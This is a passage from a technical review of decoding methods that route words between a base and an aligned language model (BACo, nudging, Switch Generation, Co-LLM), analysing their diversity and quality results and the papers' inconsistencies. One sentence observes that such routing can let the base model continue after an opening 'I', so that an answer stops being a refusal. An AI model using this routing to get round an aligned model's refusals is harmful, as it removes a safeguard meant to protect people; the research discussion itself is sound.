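1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At the start of each later word, the program tries the routing rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides which model writes.
3. That model draws a token at random from its own probabilities and keeps writing until the word is complete.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, and ends the answer only when an end marker is the aligned model's most likely next token.

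The first-token rule prevents a bad start and also uses the aligned model where, as Wang and colleagues note, the two models' predictions tend to differ more.

The ending rule is needed because switching sometimes makes each model continue text that it would have been unlikely to write. After such text, the aligned model may end the answer too soon, while the base model may repeat itself or write endless lists. The rule prevents an ending when the aligned model gives it a very low probability, but an answer can still stop early if an unusual phrase makes ending the aligned model's most likely choice. In one of ten attempts at a joke, the whole answer was "Here's one for ya."

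### The routing rules

Two of BACo's main rules use the base model's uncertainty, and two use the kind of word that comes next.

| Router | When the base model writes | When the aligned model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (BACo-P) | Its top probability is below the threshold | Otherwise |
| Entropy (BACo-H) | Its entropy is above the threshold | Otherwise |
| Punctuation (BACo-Punc) | Otherwise | The next token is punctuation or formatting, such as a line break |
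| Function words (BACo-FC) | Otherwise | The next word is a function word, such as "and" or "if" |

Entropy, which determines the effective number of choices, depends on the whole distribution, whereas the probability rule uses only the probability of the most likely token. Suppose the base model gives its first choice a probability of 40%. If two other tokens share the rest, at 35% and 25%, the entropy is 1.08, or about 3 effective choices. If 60 other tokens have 1% each, the entropy is 3.13, or about 23 effective choices. The probability rule treats these two cases alike, while an entropy threshold of 2 would use the base model only in the second case.

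Wang and colleagues also tried both rules using the aligned model's uncertainty. These versions worked less well because alignment concentrates the model's probabilities, so they vary less from one position to the next.

The two rules about kinds of words follow from the work on agreement. If the models differ mainly in style and formatting, and the aligned model does those better, it should write the line breaks and function words. The base model can then choose more of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, where readers notice variety most. The function-word rule is slower because it requires a program that identifies parts of speech, and Wang and colleagues found that the punctuation rule did about as well.

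The threshold $\gamma$ controls how much of the answer each model writes. With the probability rule, the aligned model writes everything at $\gamma = 0$, and raising $\gamma$ gives more words to the base model. With the entropy rule, raising $\gamma$ gives more words to the *aligned* model, because fewer positions exceed the threshold. The paper describes a larger $\gamma$ as favouring the base model in general, which contradicts its own definition of the entropy rule.

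The paper compares responses at different values of $\gamma$ to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. For clarity, the models always took their most likely token. At $\gamma = 1$, the girl was Mary, the dog was Spot, and they played with a ball in the park. At 0.1, Sarah sat on a porch in the town of Dogwood with Max, a dog she had rescued from a shelter. At 0, Lily and Max found a clearing full of wildflowers. The stories grew from 46 tokens to about 150 as the aligned model wrote more of the text. Routing changed the story but not the introduction, since every version opened with "Here is a story about a girl and her dog".

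### Two descriptions of the combined rule

The router with the best overall results is BACo-P-Punc, which combines the punctuation and probability rules. The paper describes it in two incompatible ways.

According to the main text, the program tries the punctuation rule first. If the next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it. Otherwise, the program applies the probability rule, and the base model writes the token only if its top probability is below $\gamma$.

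According to the appendix, the base model writes if *either* its sampled token is not punctuation or its top probability is below $\gamma$. Taken literally, this rule would have the base model write nearly every word after the first. The threshold $\gamma$ would matter only when the base model had sampled punctuation, so adjusting it could hardly change an answer.

The main-text version fits the rest of the paper much better. Wang and colleagues report that this router moves smoothly between diversity and quality as $\gamma$ changes, and that the base model's share of the words starts high and falls as the answer continues. The probability rule would produce that pattern if the base model becomes more confident as the context grows, but under the appendix version the base model's share would stay high throughout.

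The appendix probably contains a mistake, because its definition would match the main text exactly if it required *both* conditions instead of either one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of BACo's lead developers, repeats the main-text description, but this is weak confirmation because the relevant chapter reuses most of the paper's wording. The example below follows the main text.

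### One sentence through the router

Suppose someone asks for the first sentence of a story, the threshold is 0.3, and every word is a single token. The table traces an invented sentence through BACo-P-Punc with made-up probabilities. The last column shows which model would write at each point under nudging with the same threshold.

| Next token | Base model's top probability | BACo: who writes | Reason | Nudging: who writes |
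|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every | 8% | Aligned | First token | Aligned |
| Tuesday | 24% | Base | Below 30% | Aligned |
| , | 28% | Aligned | Punctuation | Aligned |
| the | 34% | Aligned | Above 30% | Base |
| ferry | 3% | Base | Below 30% | Aligned |
| carried | 11% | Base | Below 30% | Aligned |
| goats | 15% | Base | Below 30% | Aligned |
| to | 45% | Aligned | Above 30% | Base |
| the | 52% | Aligned | Above 30% | Base |
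| island | 38% | Aligned | Above 30% | Base |
| . | 61% | Aligned | Punctuation | Base |

After the full stop, the aligned model's most likely token is the end marker, so the program stops.

The base model wrote only four of the nine words, but they determine what the sentence is about. On another run with the same router, the sentence might be about a baker or a thunderstorm. The aligned model wrote the other five words, which supply the grammar and include words such as "to" and "the" that the base model would probably have chosen too.

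The order of the rules matters at the comma. The base model's top probability there was 28%, so under the probability rule alone, the base model would have written the next token and might have continued with "morning" or "night" instead of ending the phrase. Because the punctuation rule applied first, the aligned model wrote the token.

Changing the threshold changes which words each model writes. At 0.5, the base model would also write the first "the", "to" and "island". At 0.1, it would write only "ferry".

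### Why the same signal can justify opposite choices

A low top probability shows that the base model has spread its probability over many tokens, but it doesn't show whether those tokens are any good. At the start of an answer, they might begin a repeat of the question, another question or a list of links. Most of these would spoil the answer, so the aligned model should write. After "Every Tuesday, the", the top probability can be just as low, but the alternatives might be "ferry", "baker" and "train", all of which would work.

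Nudging treats every uncertain position like the first kind, which makes sense when the goal is one correct answer. The small aligned model may pick a duller word than necessary, but that doesn't hurt accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, while a bad word from the base model can ruin the solution. BACo's goal is a varied set of answers. If the aligned model chooses the word for the ferry's cargo, it may produce "passengers" nearly every time, which would make the answers less varied.

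The two methods also give the models different roles. In nudging, the base model is much larger than the aligned model and contains more knowledge, so it should write wherever it is reliable. In the BACo experiments, the two models are the same size and the aligned one is better at following instructions, so it makes sense for that model to write by default, with the base model contributing only where it adds variety.

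In practice, the two methods differ less than their thresholds suggest. BACo's extra rules give the aligned model the first token and the punctuation or function words, which covers many but not all of the stylistic positions that nudging is meant to find. For example, alignment often makes "cannot" more likely, but the word is neither punctuation nor usually the first word of an answer. After an opening "I", BACo-P-Punc might let the base model choose the next word, and the answer could stop being a refusal.

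Wang and colleagues also tried a router that judges the alternatives directly, but it did worse than the simple rules and took far more computation. At every step, another aligned model decided whether the text could reasonably continue in more than one way and whether the base model's proposed word was acceptable. In one example from its instructions, many adjectives could follow "Lily was a shy and". In another, Abe and Bob are exploring a forest, and the next word after "Abe would lead the way, followed by" should be "Bob".

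## Does word-by-word sharing beat a single model?

Wang and colleagues tested BACo with two base models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo 2 7B, each paired with its aligned version. They ran most of the tests on the Llama pair. The requests came from NoveltyBench, which has short requests with many good answers; open-ended conversations from WildChat; and Narrative-Discourse, where the model continues the plot of a film. Each method generated ten answers per request, normally at a temperature of 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 90%.

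When prompted to name a reputable job, the aligned Llama model produced "data scientist" seven times and "pilot" three times. The first eight answers from BACo included seven different jobs, among them police officer, nurse anaesthetist and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. The base model alone tended to drift into exam questions and lists.

Wang and colleagues scored the answers on 11 measures of diversity, some for wording and some for meaning, and two of quality. The quality measures are a reward model's score and perplexity, which is low when the aligned model predicts the text well. Perplexity is a harsh test for BACo because an unusual word from the base model raises perplexity even if the word is a good choice.

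### Coverage and Dominance

Varying a single model's temperature, or the threshold in BACo or Nudging, traces a trade-off curve between quality and diversity. To compare the curves, Wang and colleagues rescale both measures. For quality, 0 is the base model's score at temperature 1 and 1 is the aligned model's score at the same temperature. For diversity, 0 is the aligned model's score at temperature 1 and 1 is the highest possible score. They discard results outside these ranges.

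Coverage is the area under a method's curve. It is high if the method produces high diversity over a wide range of quality. Dominance, on which the logit ensemble scored 0.0%, is a method's share of the frontier of unbeaten trade-offs between diversity and quality.

The two can disagree, as in this invented example with two methods.

| Result | Quality | Diversity | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
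| Method A, first setting | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |
| Method A, second setting | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Method A, third setting | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Method B, first setting | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Method B, second setting | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

Leaving out the points that Wang and colleagues add to close each curve at the edges, the Coverage of method A is

$$\frac{0.7+0.5}{2}\times 0.4 + \frac{0.5+0.1}{2}\times 0.4 = 0.36$$

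Method B covers only a narrow range of quality, so its Coverage is 0.14.

Dominance assigns each frontier point the part of the frontier closest to it. The frontier runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in quality, and the midpoint between B's last point and A's point is 0.75, so B gets 70% of the quality range. The same calculation gives B 64% of the diversity range. B's Dominance is the harmonic mean of the two, 67%, and A's is 33%.

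A has more than twice B's Coverage but only half its Dominance. A might suit someone who wants one control for many purposes, but B is the better choice for someone who needs fairly good and fairly varied answers, because it outperforms A throughout that range.

### The results

The table gives averages for the Llama models over all three datasets.

| Method | Coverage: wording | Coverage: meaning | Coverage: overall | Dominance: wording | Dominance: meaning | Dominance: overall |
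|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| Aligned model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% | 32.7% |

BACo has by far the highest Coverage, more than twice that of the aligned model. But the aligned model, using only a temperature setting, has the highest overall Dominance. BACo leads on variety of meaning, while the aligned model leads on variety of wording.

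Wang and colleagues attribute the aligned model's lexical score to high temperatures, which make it write long, poor text full of rare words. That explanation is reasonable, but it also exposes a weakness in the measures, because lexical diversity scores don't distinguish odd words from original ones, and BACo takes many odd words from the base model. Temperature also produced 29% of the best trade-offs for meaning, so it can't affect only phrasing.

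Prompting an aligned model for variety did poorly. On NoveltyBench, paraphrasing the request accounted for 6.8% of the frontier, and asking for further answers in the same conversation accounted for 1.1%. However, the results show no curve for these methods, and a method with few settings has few chances to reach the frontier.

BACo's advantage also depends heavily on the dataset. On NoveltyBench, its Coverage was 0.474, compared with 0.200 for the aligned model and 0.176 for Nudging. The scores on the film plots were much closer, with 0.271 for BACo and 0.199 for Nudging. If the overall averages weight the three datasets equally, the WildChat scores must be about 0.46 for BACo and 0.41 for Nudging. Most of BACo's lead over Nudging therefore comes from the short, simple requests in NoveltyBench.

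Wang and colleagues' claim that the gains extend to OLMo 2 is only partly right. On NoveltyBench, BACo had the highest Dominance with the OLMo 2 pair, 44.0% against 30.5% for the aligned model. Its Coverage was 0.236, below Nudging's 0.281 and only slightly above the aligned model's 0.209. This is nearly the reverse of the Llama result, where BACo clearly beat the aligned model on Coverage but lost on overall Dominance.

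### Where the 21.3% comes from

The abstract that Wang and colleagues published at ICML gives a "21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality" for the best router. The paper also credits random switching with a 19.0% improvement. Both figures come out exactly if one subtracts 0.261 from a Coverage score:

$$0.474 - 0.261 = 0.213 \qquad\qquad 0.451 - 0.261 = 0.190$$

The best router's score of 0.474 and the random router's 0.451 are for NoveltyBench alone, while Nudging's 0.261 is an average over all three datasets. If the headline figure comes from these scores, it compares results from different sets of prompts.

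A consistent comparison gives 0.142 over the three datasets (0.403 minus 0.261) or 0.274 on NoveltyBench (0.474 minus 0.200). The paper also reports both differences. The three-dataset figure is the better summary because it uses all the data. These numbers are differences in area on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 21.3% figure does not mean that the answers were 21.3% better or more varied.

### Random switching does surprisingly well

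If the router's choices matter, BACo should do much better than a router that picks a model at random for each word. Wang and colleagues compared the two on NoveltyBench. The random router's setting is its probability of choosing the base model.

| Router | Coverage: wording | Coverage: meaning | Coverage: overall | Dominance: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and punctuation | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.474 | 31.0% |
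| Random | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.451 | 21.7% |
| Entropy and punctuation | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 17.5% |
| Probability and function words | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.421 | 17.6% |
| Probability only | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.415 | 6.7% |
| Function words only | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 4.0% |
| Judge model | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.278 | 1.6% |

(Dominance here is each router's share of a frontier made up only of these seven routers' results.)

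Random switching came second on both overall scores. It reached 95% of the best router's Coverage and beat the probability rule used alone, even for variety of meaning. Most of BACo's Coverage on this dataset therefore seems to come from simply mixing the two models and from the fixed rules about first tokens, whole words and endings, which don't depend on the router.

Wang and colleagues argue that random switching looks competitive but isn't, because its diversity gains are mostly in wording. Their main evidence is that the random router contributed no points to the frontier when diversity was measured by semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, a program groups answers that imply one another, adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. The score is high when there are many groups with similar probabilities.

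This measure calls for some caution. Under the paper's formula, ten answers can score at most $\log 10$, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms, but the paper lists 2.60 for BACo's answers about reputable jobs. Either the logarithms have a different base or the program computes something else.

An outside test raises a more serious concern about semantic entropy. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) made pairs of stories with four known degrees of difference: identical stories, stories with half their words replaced by synonyms, stories that told their events in opposite orders, and stories from different prompts. Embedding dissimilarity correlated at 0.85 with the true order. Semantic entropy correlated at −0.41, so it tended to rank the pairs backwards. It may work better on sets of ten short answers than on pairs of stories, but a result that rests mainly on semantic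 entropy needs support from other measures.

A good router probably improves the variety of meaning, but by much less than the gap between BACo and a single model. The probability rule had a modest advantage over random switching on embedding dissimilarity and the Vendi score, and adding the punctuation rule raised Coverage for meaning from 0.397 to 0.452.

### Two aligned models instead of one

Switching between any two models might add some variety, because they would write different things. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second aligned one. They combined the aligned Llama-3-8B with an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, used the best router, and gave the more diverse model the base model's role.

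With a second aligned model, Coverage on NoveltyBench fell from 0.474 to 0.014, and Dominance was 5.7%, compared with 50.9% for BACo. The diversity score is zero when a set of answers is no more diverse than the aligned model's at temperature 1, so a Coverage of 0.014 means that the second aligned model added almost no diversity.

This is good evidence that switching alone is not enough and that one model has to be more varied than the other. It doesn't show that the more varied model must be a base model. The experiment used only one pair of aligned models, which came from the same developer and probably had similar training. Aligned models from different developers might disagree more. A checkpoint from partway through alignment might also work, perhaps better than the base model, and Wang and colleagues suggest trying this.

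### What human raters preferred

Four computer-science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 requests from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat. For each request, they read three answers from each method, scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, chose the more diverse set, and picked the most creative of the six answers. The win rates below are for BACo.

| | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
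|---|---|---|
| Quality of the aligned model's answers | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality of BACo's answers | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| BACo more diverse overall | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| BACo more diverse in format | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| BACo more diverse in content | 77.1% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer from BACo | 79.6% | 61.8% |

The paper summarises the quality result as a 42.8% higher average rating, which is the figure for NoveltyBench alone. On WildChat, the difference was 11%.

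People strongly preferred BACo even though Wang and colleagues had adjusted both methods so that the reward model rated them about equally (5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo). An example in the paper suggests why. A 74-year-old woman in Corfu asks for an email inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. For this request, the aligned model ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three emails started well and then broke down into strings of unrelated words. Raters gave those two 2.8 and 3.5, and gave the coherent one 4.5. BACo's emails were all readable, and two of them invented a name for the boyfriend where the aligned model had left a blank.

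Matching the reward scores evidently required running the aligned model at a very high temperature. The ratings therefore show that BACo is a better way to get variety than raising the temperature that far. They don't show whether people prefer BACo's answers to those of an aligned model at its usual settings, which would be less varied but free of gibberish.

Some of BACo's wins on diversity may really be wins on quality, because raters were told to choose the other set if one contained so much gibberish that its diversity was hard to judge. Raters also agreed only weakly about diversity. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for creativity. They agreed closely about quality.

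If the reward model barely penalises an email that ends in nonsense, then the automatic tests overrated the aligned model at high temperatures. If people scored the answers instead, the aligned model's 39% share of the frontier would probably shrink, which would favour BACo.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. Wang and colleagues also switched off the "thinking" that newer models do before they answer. This may matter less for diversity than expected, since Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 to the weights and not to the reasoning format. But people normally use reasoning models with the reasoning switched on. If the two models also took turns writing the reasoning, a single bad word from the base model could cause errors in everything after it, and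 these experiments don't show how often that would happen.

Sahu and colleagues tested BACo with newer models. They used it to create training data for their own method and also ran BACo, with its best router, as a baseline on the film plots. The table compares BACo with the aligned model for four pairs. The "plot difference" is a judge model's estimate of how many changes to characters and events would turn one story into another. The writing score, out of 10, comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about prose. Higher is better throughout.

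| Model | Embedding dissimilarity: BACo / aligned | Vendi score: BACo / aligned | Plot difference: BACo / aligned | Writing score: BACo / aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 / 0.309 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 0.374 / 0.366 | 5.73 / 5.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.348 / 0.290 | 3.20 / 2.68 | 0.476 / 0.442 | 6.47 / 6.17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.259 / 0.250 | 2.57 / 2.36 | 0.370 / 0.416 | 6.17 / 5.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.265 / 0.399 | 2.97 / 3.26 | 0.395 / 0.453 | 6.86 / 6.56 |

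Only Qwen2.5 7B shows a gain in every column, though a judge model rated its BACo stories slightly lower for coherence, fluency and relevance. With Qwen3 8B, BACo's stories were less varied than the aligned model's by all three diversity measures, but better written. With Llama 3.1, which set was more varied depends on the measure.

BACo did not increase the share of unique names in the Llama stories, though the base model ought to help with names. Of all the names in the stories for a given prompt, 17.9% were unique with BACo and 18.1% with the aligned model. The plots already introduce some of the characters, which limits how many new names a story needs. This limit can't fully explain the result, because the single model that Sahu and colleagues trained on BACo's output reached 37.1%.

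These results are much less favourable to BACo than its developers' own, but they don't directly contradict them. Sahu and colleagues tried one setting for each method instead of tracing curves across settings, and they don't report BACo's threshold. If the threshold left most words to the aligned model, BACo would add little variety. Sahu and colleagues also used the dataset on which BACo had the lowest Coverage in the original tests. Still, anyone applying BACo to a new pair of models can't count on more varied stories without first adjusting the threshold for that pair.

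## Can a model learn when to hand over?

BACo follows rules that its developers wrote. Developers can instead train the router on many half-finished answers, each labelled with the model that continued it best. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called Switch Generation in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

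Switch Generation normally uses three checkpoints of one model: the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and the fully aligned version. They take turns writing segments of 50 tokens, or about two sentences. The aligned model always writes the first and last segments. A fourth model, the switcher, chooses which checkpoint writes each segment in between.

The switcher starts as a copy of the aligned model. Its prompt contains the request, the answer so far with markers showing who wrote each part, and a question asking for the number of the model that should write next. The program reads the switcher's probability for each number and applies nucleus sampling with a threshold of 70%. Suppose the base model gets 55%, the aligned model 30% and the fine-tuned model 15%. The first two together pass 70%, so the program drops the fine-tuned model and picks the base model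 65% of the time and the aligned model 35%. The order of writers can therefore differ between answers, which adds variety.

### How the switcher learns

Nobody can easily say by looking which model should write the fourth segment of an answer, so Feng and colleagues find out by trial:

1. Randomly chosen models write part of an answer to a training request, stopping at a random point between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
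2. Each of the three models adds one segment to this partial answer, which gives three versions.
3. Randomly chosen models finish each version 32 times.
4. The program scores every finished answer by the task's own measure, such as whether it is correct, and averages the 32 scores for each version.
5. The model with the highest average becomes the label for that request and partial answer.

They collect 10,000 labelled examples per task, which takes 960,000 finished answers, and then fine-tune the switcher to produce the right number. They train one switcher on all tasks together and a separate one for each task.

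The table shows one training example with invented scores, for a quiz question.

| Who writes the next segment | Correct answers out of 32 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned model | 9 | 0.28 |
| Aligned model | 11 | 0.34 |

The label is the base model, but its lead over the aligned model is only 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.12, so another 32 attempts might well reverse it. A lead of 30 to 2 would produce the same label. Over thousands of examples, much of this noise should cancel out. A more lasting problem is that the scores show which model is best when the later choices are random, whereas in real use the trained switcher makes those choices.

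### Results on 18 tasks

The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, creativity and several other abilities. On 16 of the 18 tasks, at least one method of combining the three checkpoints beat every checkpoint used alone. Switch Generation had the best score on 13 tasks and beat the other combination methods by 12.9% on average.

That is a relative gain, so small improvements on very hard tasks raise it a lot. On WikiDYK, a test of factual knowledge, the score rose from 4.58% for the best alternative to 5.75%, a relative gain of 26% but only nine more correct answers out of 765. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the score rose from 58.1% to 59.6%. The clearest improvement was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, where the score rose from 45.9% to 58.3%.

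Two of the tasks measure variety directly. In one, the system writes ten reviews of each of 200 films, and the score is the average distance between the reviews' embeddings. The other tests how well the system produces random numbers, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Film reviews (higher is better) | Random numbers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.76 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.82 | 0.90 |
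| Aligned model | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Switcher trained on all tasks | 14.14 | 0.41 |
| Switcher trained on this task | 17.39 | 0.44 |
| Logit merging | 10.75 | 0.22 |
| Proxy tuning | 19.56 | 0.37 |

The task-specific switcher produced film reviews that were far more varied than the aligned model's and more varied even than the base model's. But the reviews weren't scored for quality, so we can't tell whether the variety comes from different opinions or from text that wandered off the subject. Part of the measured difference between reviews also comes from the prompts. Five of each film's ten reviews were written with a plot summary and five without, so 25 of the 45 pairs per film compare reviews written from different information.

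Switching made no real difference on random numbers, probably because the aligned model always writes the first 50 tokens and the answer is usually complete before another model can take over. The same rule would limit variety in any short answer, such as a name or a travel destination. In longer answers, the aligned model still writes the opening, where alignment can narrow the choices most.

### Why blending looked so weak

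Logit merging and proxy tuning did well on these two tasks but badly on most of the others. The two methods averaged 19.0 points across the tasks, compared with 31.2 for methods that send each request to a single model. The settings explain some of this.

Logit merging gave each of the three checkpoints a weight of one third. On eight of the 18 tasks, the merged model scored lower than all three checkpoints. On ScienceMeter, which asks whether a scientific passage supports a claim, the checkpoints scored between 29.8% and 60.6%, and the merged model scored 10.5%. Such a low score suggests a more basic problem than a good model being averaged with weaker ones, perhaps that the merged text often lacked a readable answer. In the DeRa experiments, by contrast, an equal blend of an aligned model and its reference lost very little quality.

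The proxy-tuning baseline didn't use a small pair of models to steer a large one. It added the difference between the best and the worst checkpoint to the best:

$$s_{\text{best}} + (s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}) = 2\,s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}$$

If the aligned model is best and the base model worst, the formula is scaled proxy tuning with $\alpha = 2$, which pushes the output away from the base model. On film reviews, the order is reversed. If Feng and colleagues ranked the checkpoints separately for each task, the formula there exaggerated the base model's differences from the aligned one, which would explain a diversity score well above the base model's. The formula doesn't test a moderate mixture of the two models in either case.

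### Does the training matter?

A random switcher came close to the best rule in the BACo experiments, so it is a natural baseline here too. Feng and colleagues compared their task-specific switchers with random choice and with an untrained switcher, which is the aligned model given the same prompt. PopQA consists of factual questions, and Pluralism covers differing human values.

| Switcher | TruthfulQA | Pluralism | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | PopQA |
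|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 39.2 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 |
| Untrained | 31.1 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 |
| Random | 27.1 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 |

The paper states that the trained switcher won on all five tasks, but random switching did better on Pluralism. On the other four, the trained switcher scored 5 to 15 points higher than random switching. On GSM8K, random switching scored well below the aligned model alone (56.8%), so choosing the wrong model to write can spoil a solution. The comparison leaves out film reviews and random numbers, so it is unknown whether the trained switcher adds more variety than random switching.

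The evidence about *what* the switcher learns is also weak. Feng and colleagues report that it uses helpful sequences of models more often than unhelpful ones, but helpfulness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how often a sequence appears ($R^2 = 0.017$). A more informative pattern is that the switcher used the aligned model mostly at the beginning and end of answers, and the other two mostly in the middle. In BACo, by contrast, the base model contributes most near the start.

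The skill carries over to other sets of models. Without retraining, the general switcher combined only the base and aligned checkpoints and beat the better of the two by 3.4 to 7.5 points on three tasks. It also improved results by 2 to 3 points with the checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer.

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of 26 ways to combine models, is less favourable. It tested Switch Generation on two other groups of models, and also tested nudging, which has a fixed threshold and needs no training. The scores are averages over six kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

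| Models combined | Best single model | Switch Generation | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models fine-tuned for different subjects | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Three general-purpose models | 0.582 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The trained switcher did no better than the simple rule in either group. Its scores on programming were especially low, perhaps because another model can take over in the middle of a function. But neither group paired a base model with its aligned version, which is what Switch Generation was designed for, and the paper describes its versions of the methods as adaptations, not exact reproductions.

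### Putting the result back into one model

Running four models for each answer takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues also tried distillation. They fine-tuned the aligned model on answers from the full system, then used it alone. It kept 57.5% of the gain with about a quarter of the inference compute. They suggest that this works because the aligned model was once the base model and still has some of its earlier abilities. The 57.5% is an overall figure for task scores, so it doesn't measure how much variety the single model kept. Sahu and colleagues tested variety more directly and found that a model trained on BACo's stories used more unique names than BACo itself.

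### Learning the handover from finished text

An earlier method avoids the trial answers altogether. In Co-LLM, which Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, a small fine-tuned model decides before every token whether to write it or hand over to an assistant, usually a larger model. The decision is a single probability $h$, computed from the small model's internal state. During training, the next token gets the probability

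$$P(v) = (1-h)\,P_{\text{small}}(v) + h\,P_{\text{assistant}}(v)$$

This is the arithmetic mixture with a weight that the model learns to set for each token. Training adjusts the small model and $h$ together to make the tokens of good example answers as likely as possible. Suppose the correct next token is a number, and the small model gives it a probability of 10% while the assistant gives it 80%. The mixture gives it 24% with $h = 0.2$ and 73% with $h = 0.9$. Training therefore raises $h$ at places like this one without anyone having to label them.

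In one experiment, the small model was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the assistant was the pretrained Llama-2-70B, so a base model supplied knowledge to a model that could already follow the task's format.

| Percentage correct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned model alone | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Large pretrained model alone | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Random switching | 17.0 | 6.1 |
| Learned switching | 45.0 | 15.1 |

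Learning made a large difference, but the system still needed tuning. At inference time, it hands over when $h$ passes a threshold, and Shen and colleagues had to choose that threshold separately for each task. They also used greedy decoding throughout, so their results don't measure variety.

### The case against training a router for variety, and some answers to it

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for not training a router for BACo. First, simple rules already bring large gains. Second, no single measure captures diversity, and training on several at once could pull the router in conflicting directions. Third, diversity can only be measured over a group of answers, so each training example takes a lot of compute.

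Switch Generation's procedure illustrates the last reason. For a quiz question, each of the 32 continuations gets its own score. If every score needed a group of ten answers, one training example would take 960 continuations instead of 96. Scoring the 32 continuations as one group would avoid this, but it would miss any variety in how answers start, because they all begin with the same partial answer. The paper doesn't explain how training turned the film-review measure, which applies to a set of ten, into a score for a single continuation.

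Routing is easier when the router decides only once per request. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such a router directly on a score for whole sets of answers. The score combines diversity and quality by adding up the reward scores of all the distinct answers in a set of 50 and dividing by the highest possible total. They measured 18 open models on 1,000 WildChat requests, then used 700 of those requests to train the router to predict the best model for each new request.

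The router reached 26.3% of the maximum, compared with 23.8% for the best single model and 33.0% for a perfect choice every time, so it captured about a quarter of the possible gain. It scored higher because its answers were better, even though its sets contained *fewer* distinct answers than the best single model's (38.1 against 42.6). This supports the worry about measures. The router was also sensitive to wording. The models normally listed many answers in one response, and when they gave one answer at a time, the same router scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

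Co-LLM's training objective might offer another way round the problem, though Shen and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. If the example answers are varied human writing, training the router to maximise their likelihood already rewards variety, so no group score is needed. In the earlier example of a girl's name, the aligned model strongly favoured Lily, while the base model spread its probability over three names. If human authors used the three names equally often, the base model would predict their choices much better on average, and training would raise the base model's share at that word. At a word such as "followed", where nearly all authors agree, the more confident model would do better. However, the router would also learn to imitate careless writing.

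Even a well-trained router can only choose among the continuations its models offer. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, prove that choosing token by token can't guarantee a near-best answer unless at least one model continues well from *every* possible partial answer, including bad ones. Switching makes this harder, because it can create text that none of the models would have written alone. They therefore use a router that also adds its own logits to those of the chosen model. With three Llama models specialised in mathematics, code and instructions, this method averaged 56.6% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the best specialist. On nearly every test, it also beat a version that only chose between models.

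The same remedy could reduce variety. Wherever the router and the chosen model agree, adding their logits makes the result more concentrated than either. If both give one word 60% and another 40%, the sum gives them 69% and 31%. A version meant for open-ended writing would probably need to average the logits instead.

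## How has base-model drafting fared in creative writing and idea generation?

Creative writing has no correct answers, so test results depend heavily on what the judges look for. People may find a poem original or enjoyable, but not both. Base models can therefore come out far ahead or far behind, depending on whether a study measures originality or enjoyment.

### Originality and pleasantness

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions on tasks where predictability is a drawback. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models chose 7 slightly more often than the other numbers. Alignment strengthened this bias, which people also have, and Meta's own aligned version chose 7 most of the time. Adjusting the temperature didn't solve the problem.

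The models also played two games against a program that had access to each model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. The middle three aligned versions come from Tulu 3, an open training recipe.

| Player (70B models) | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
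| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
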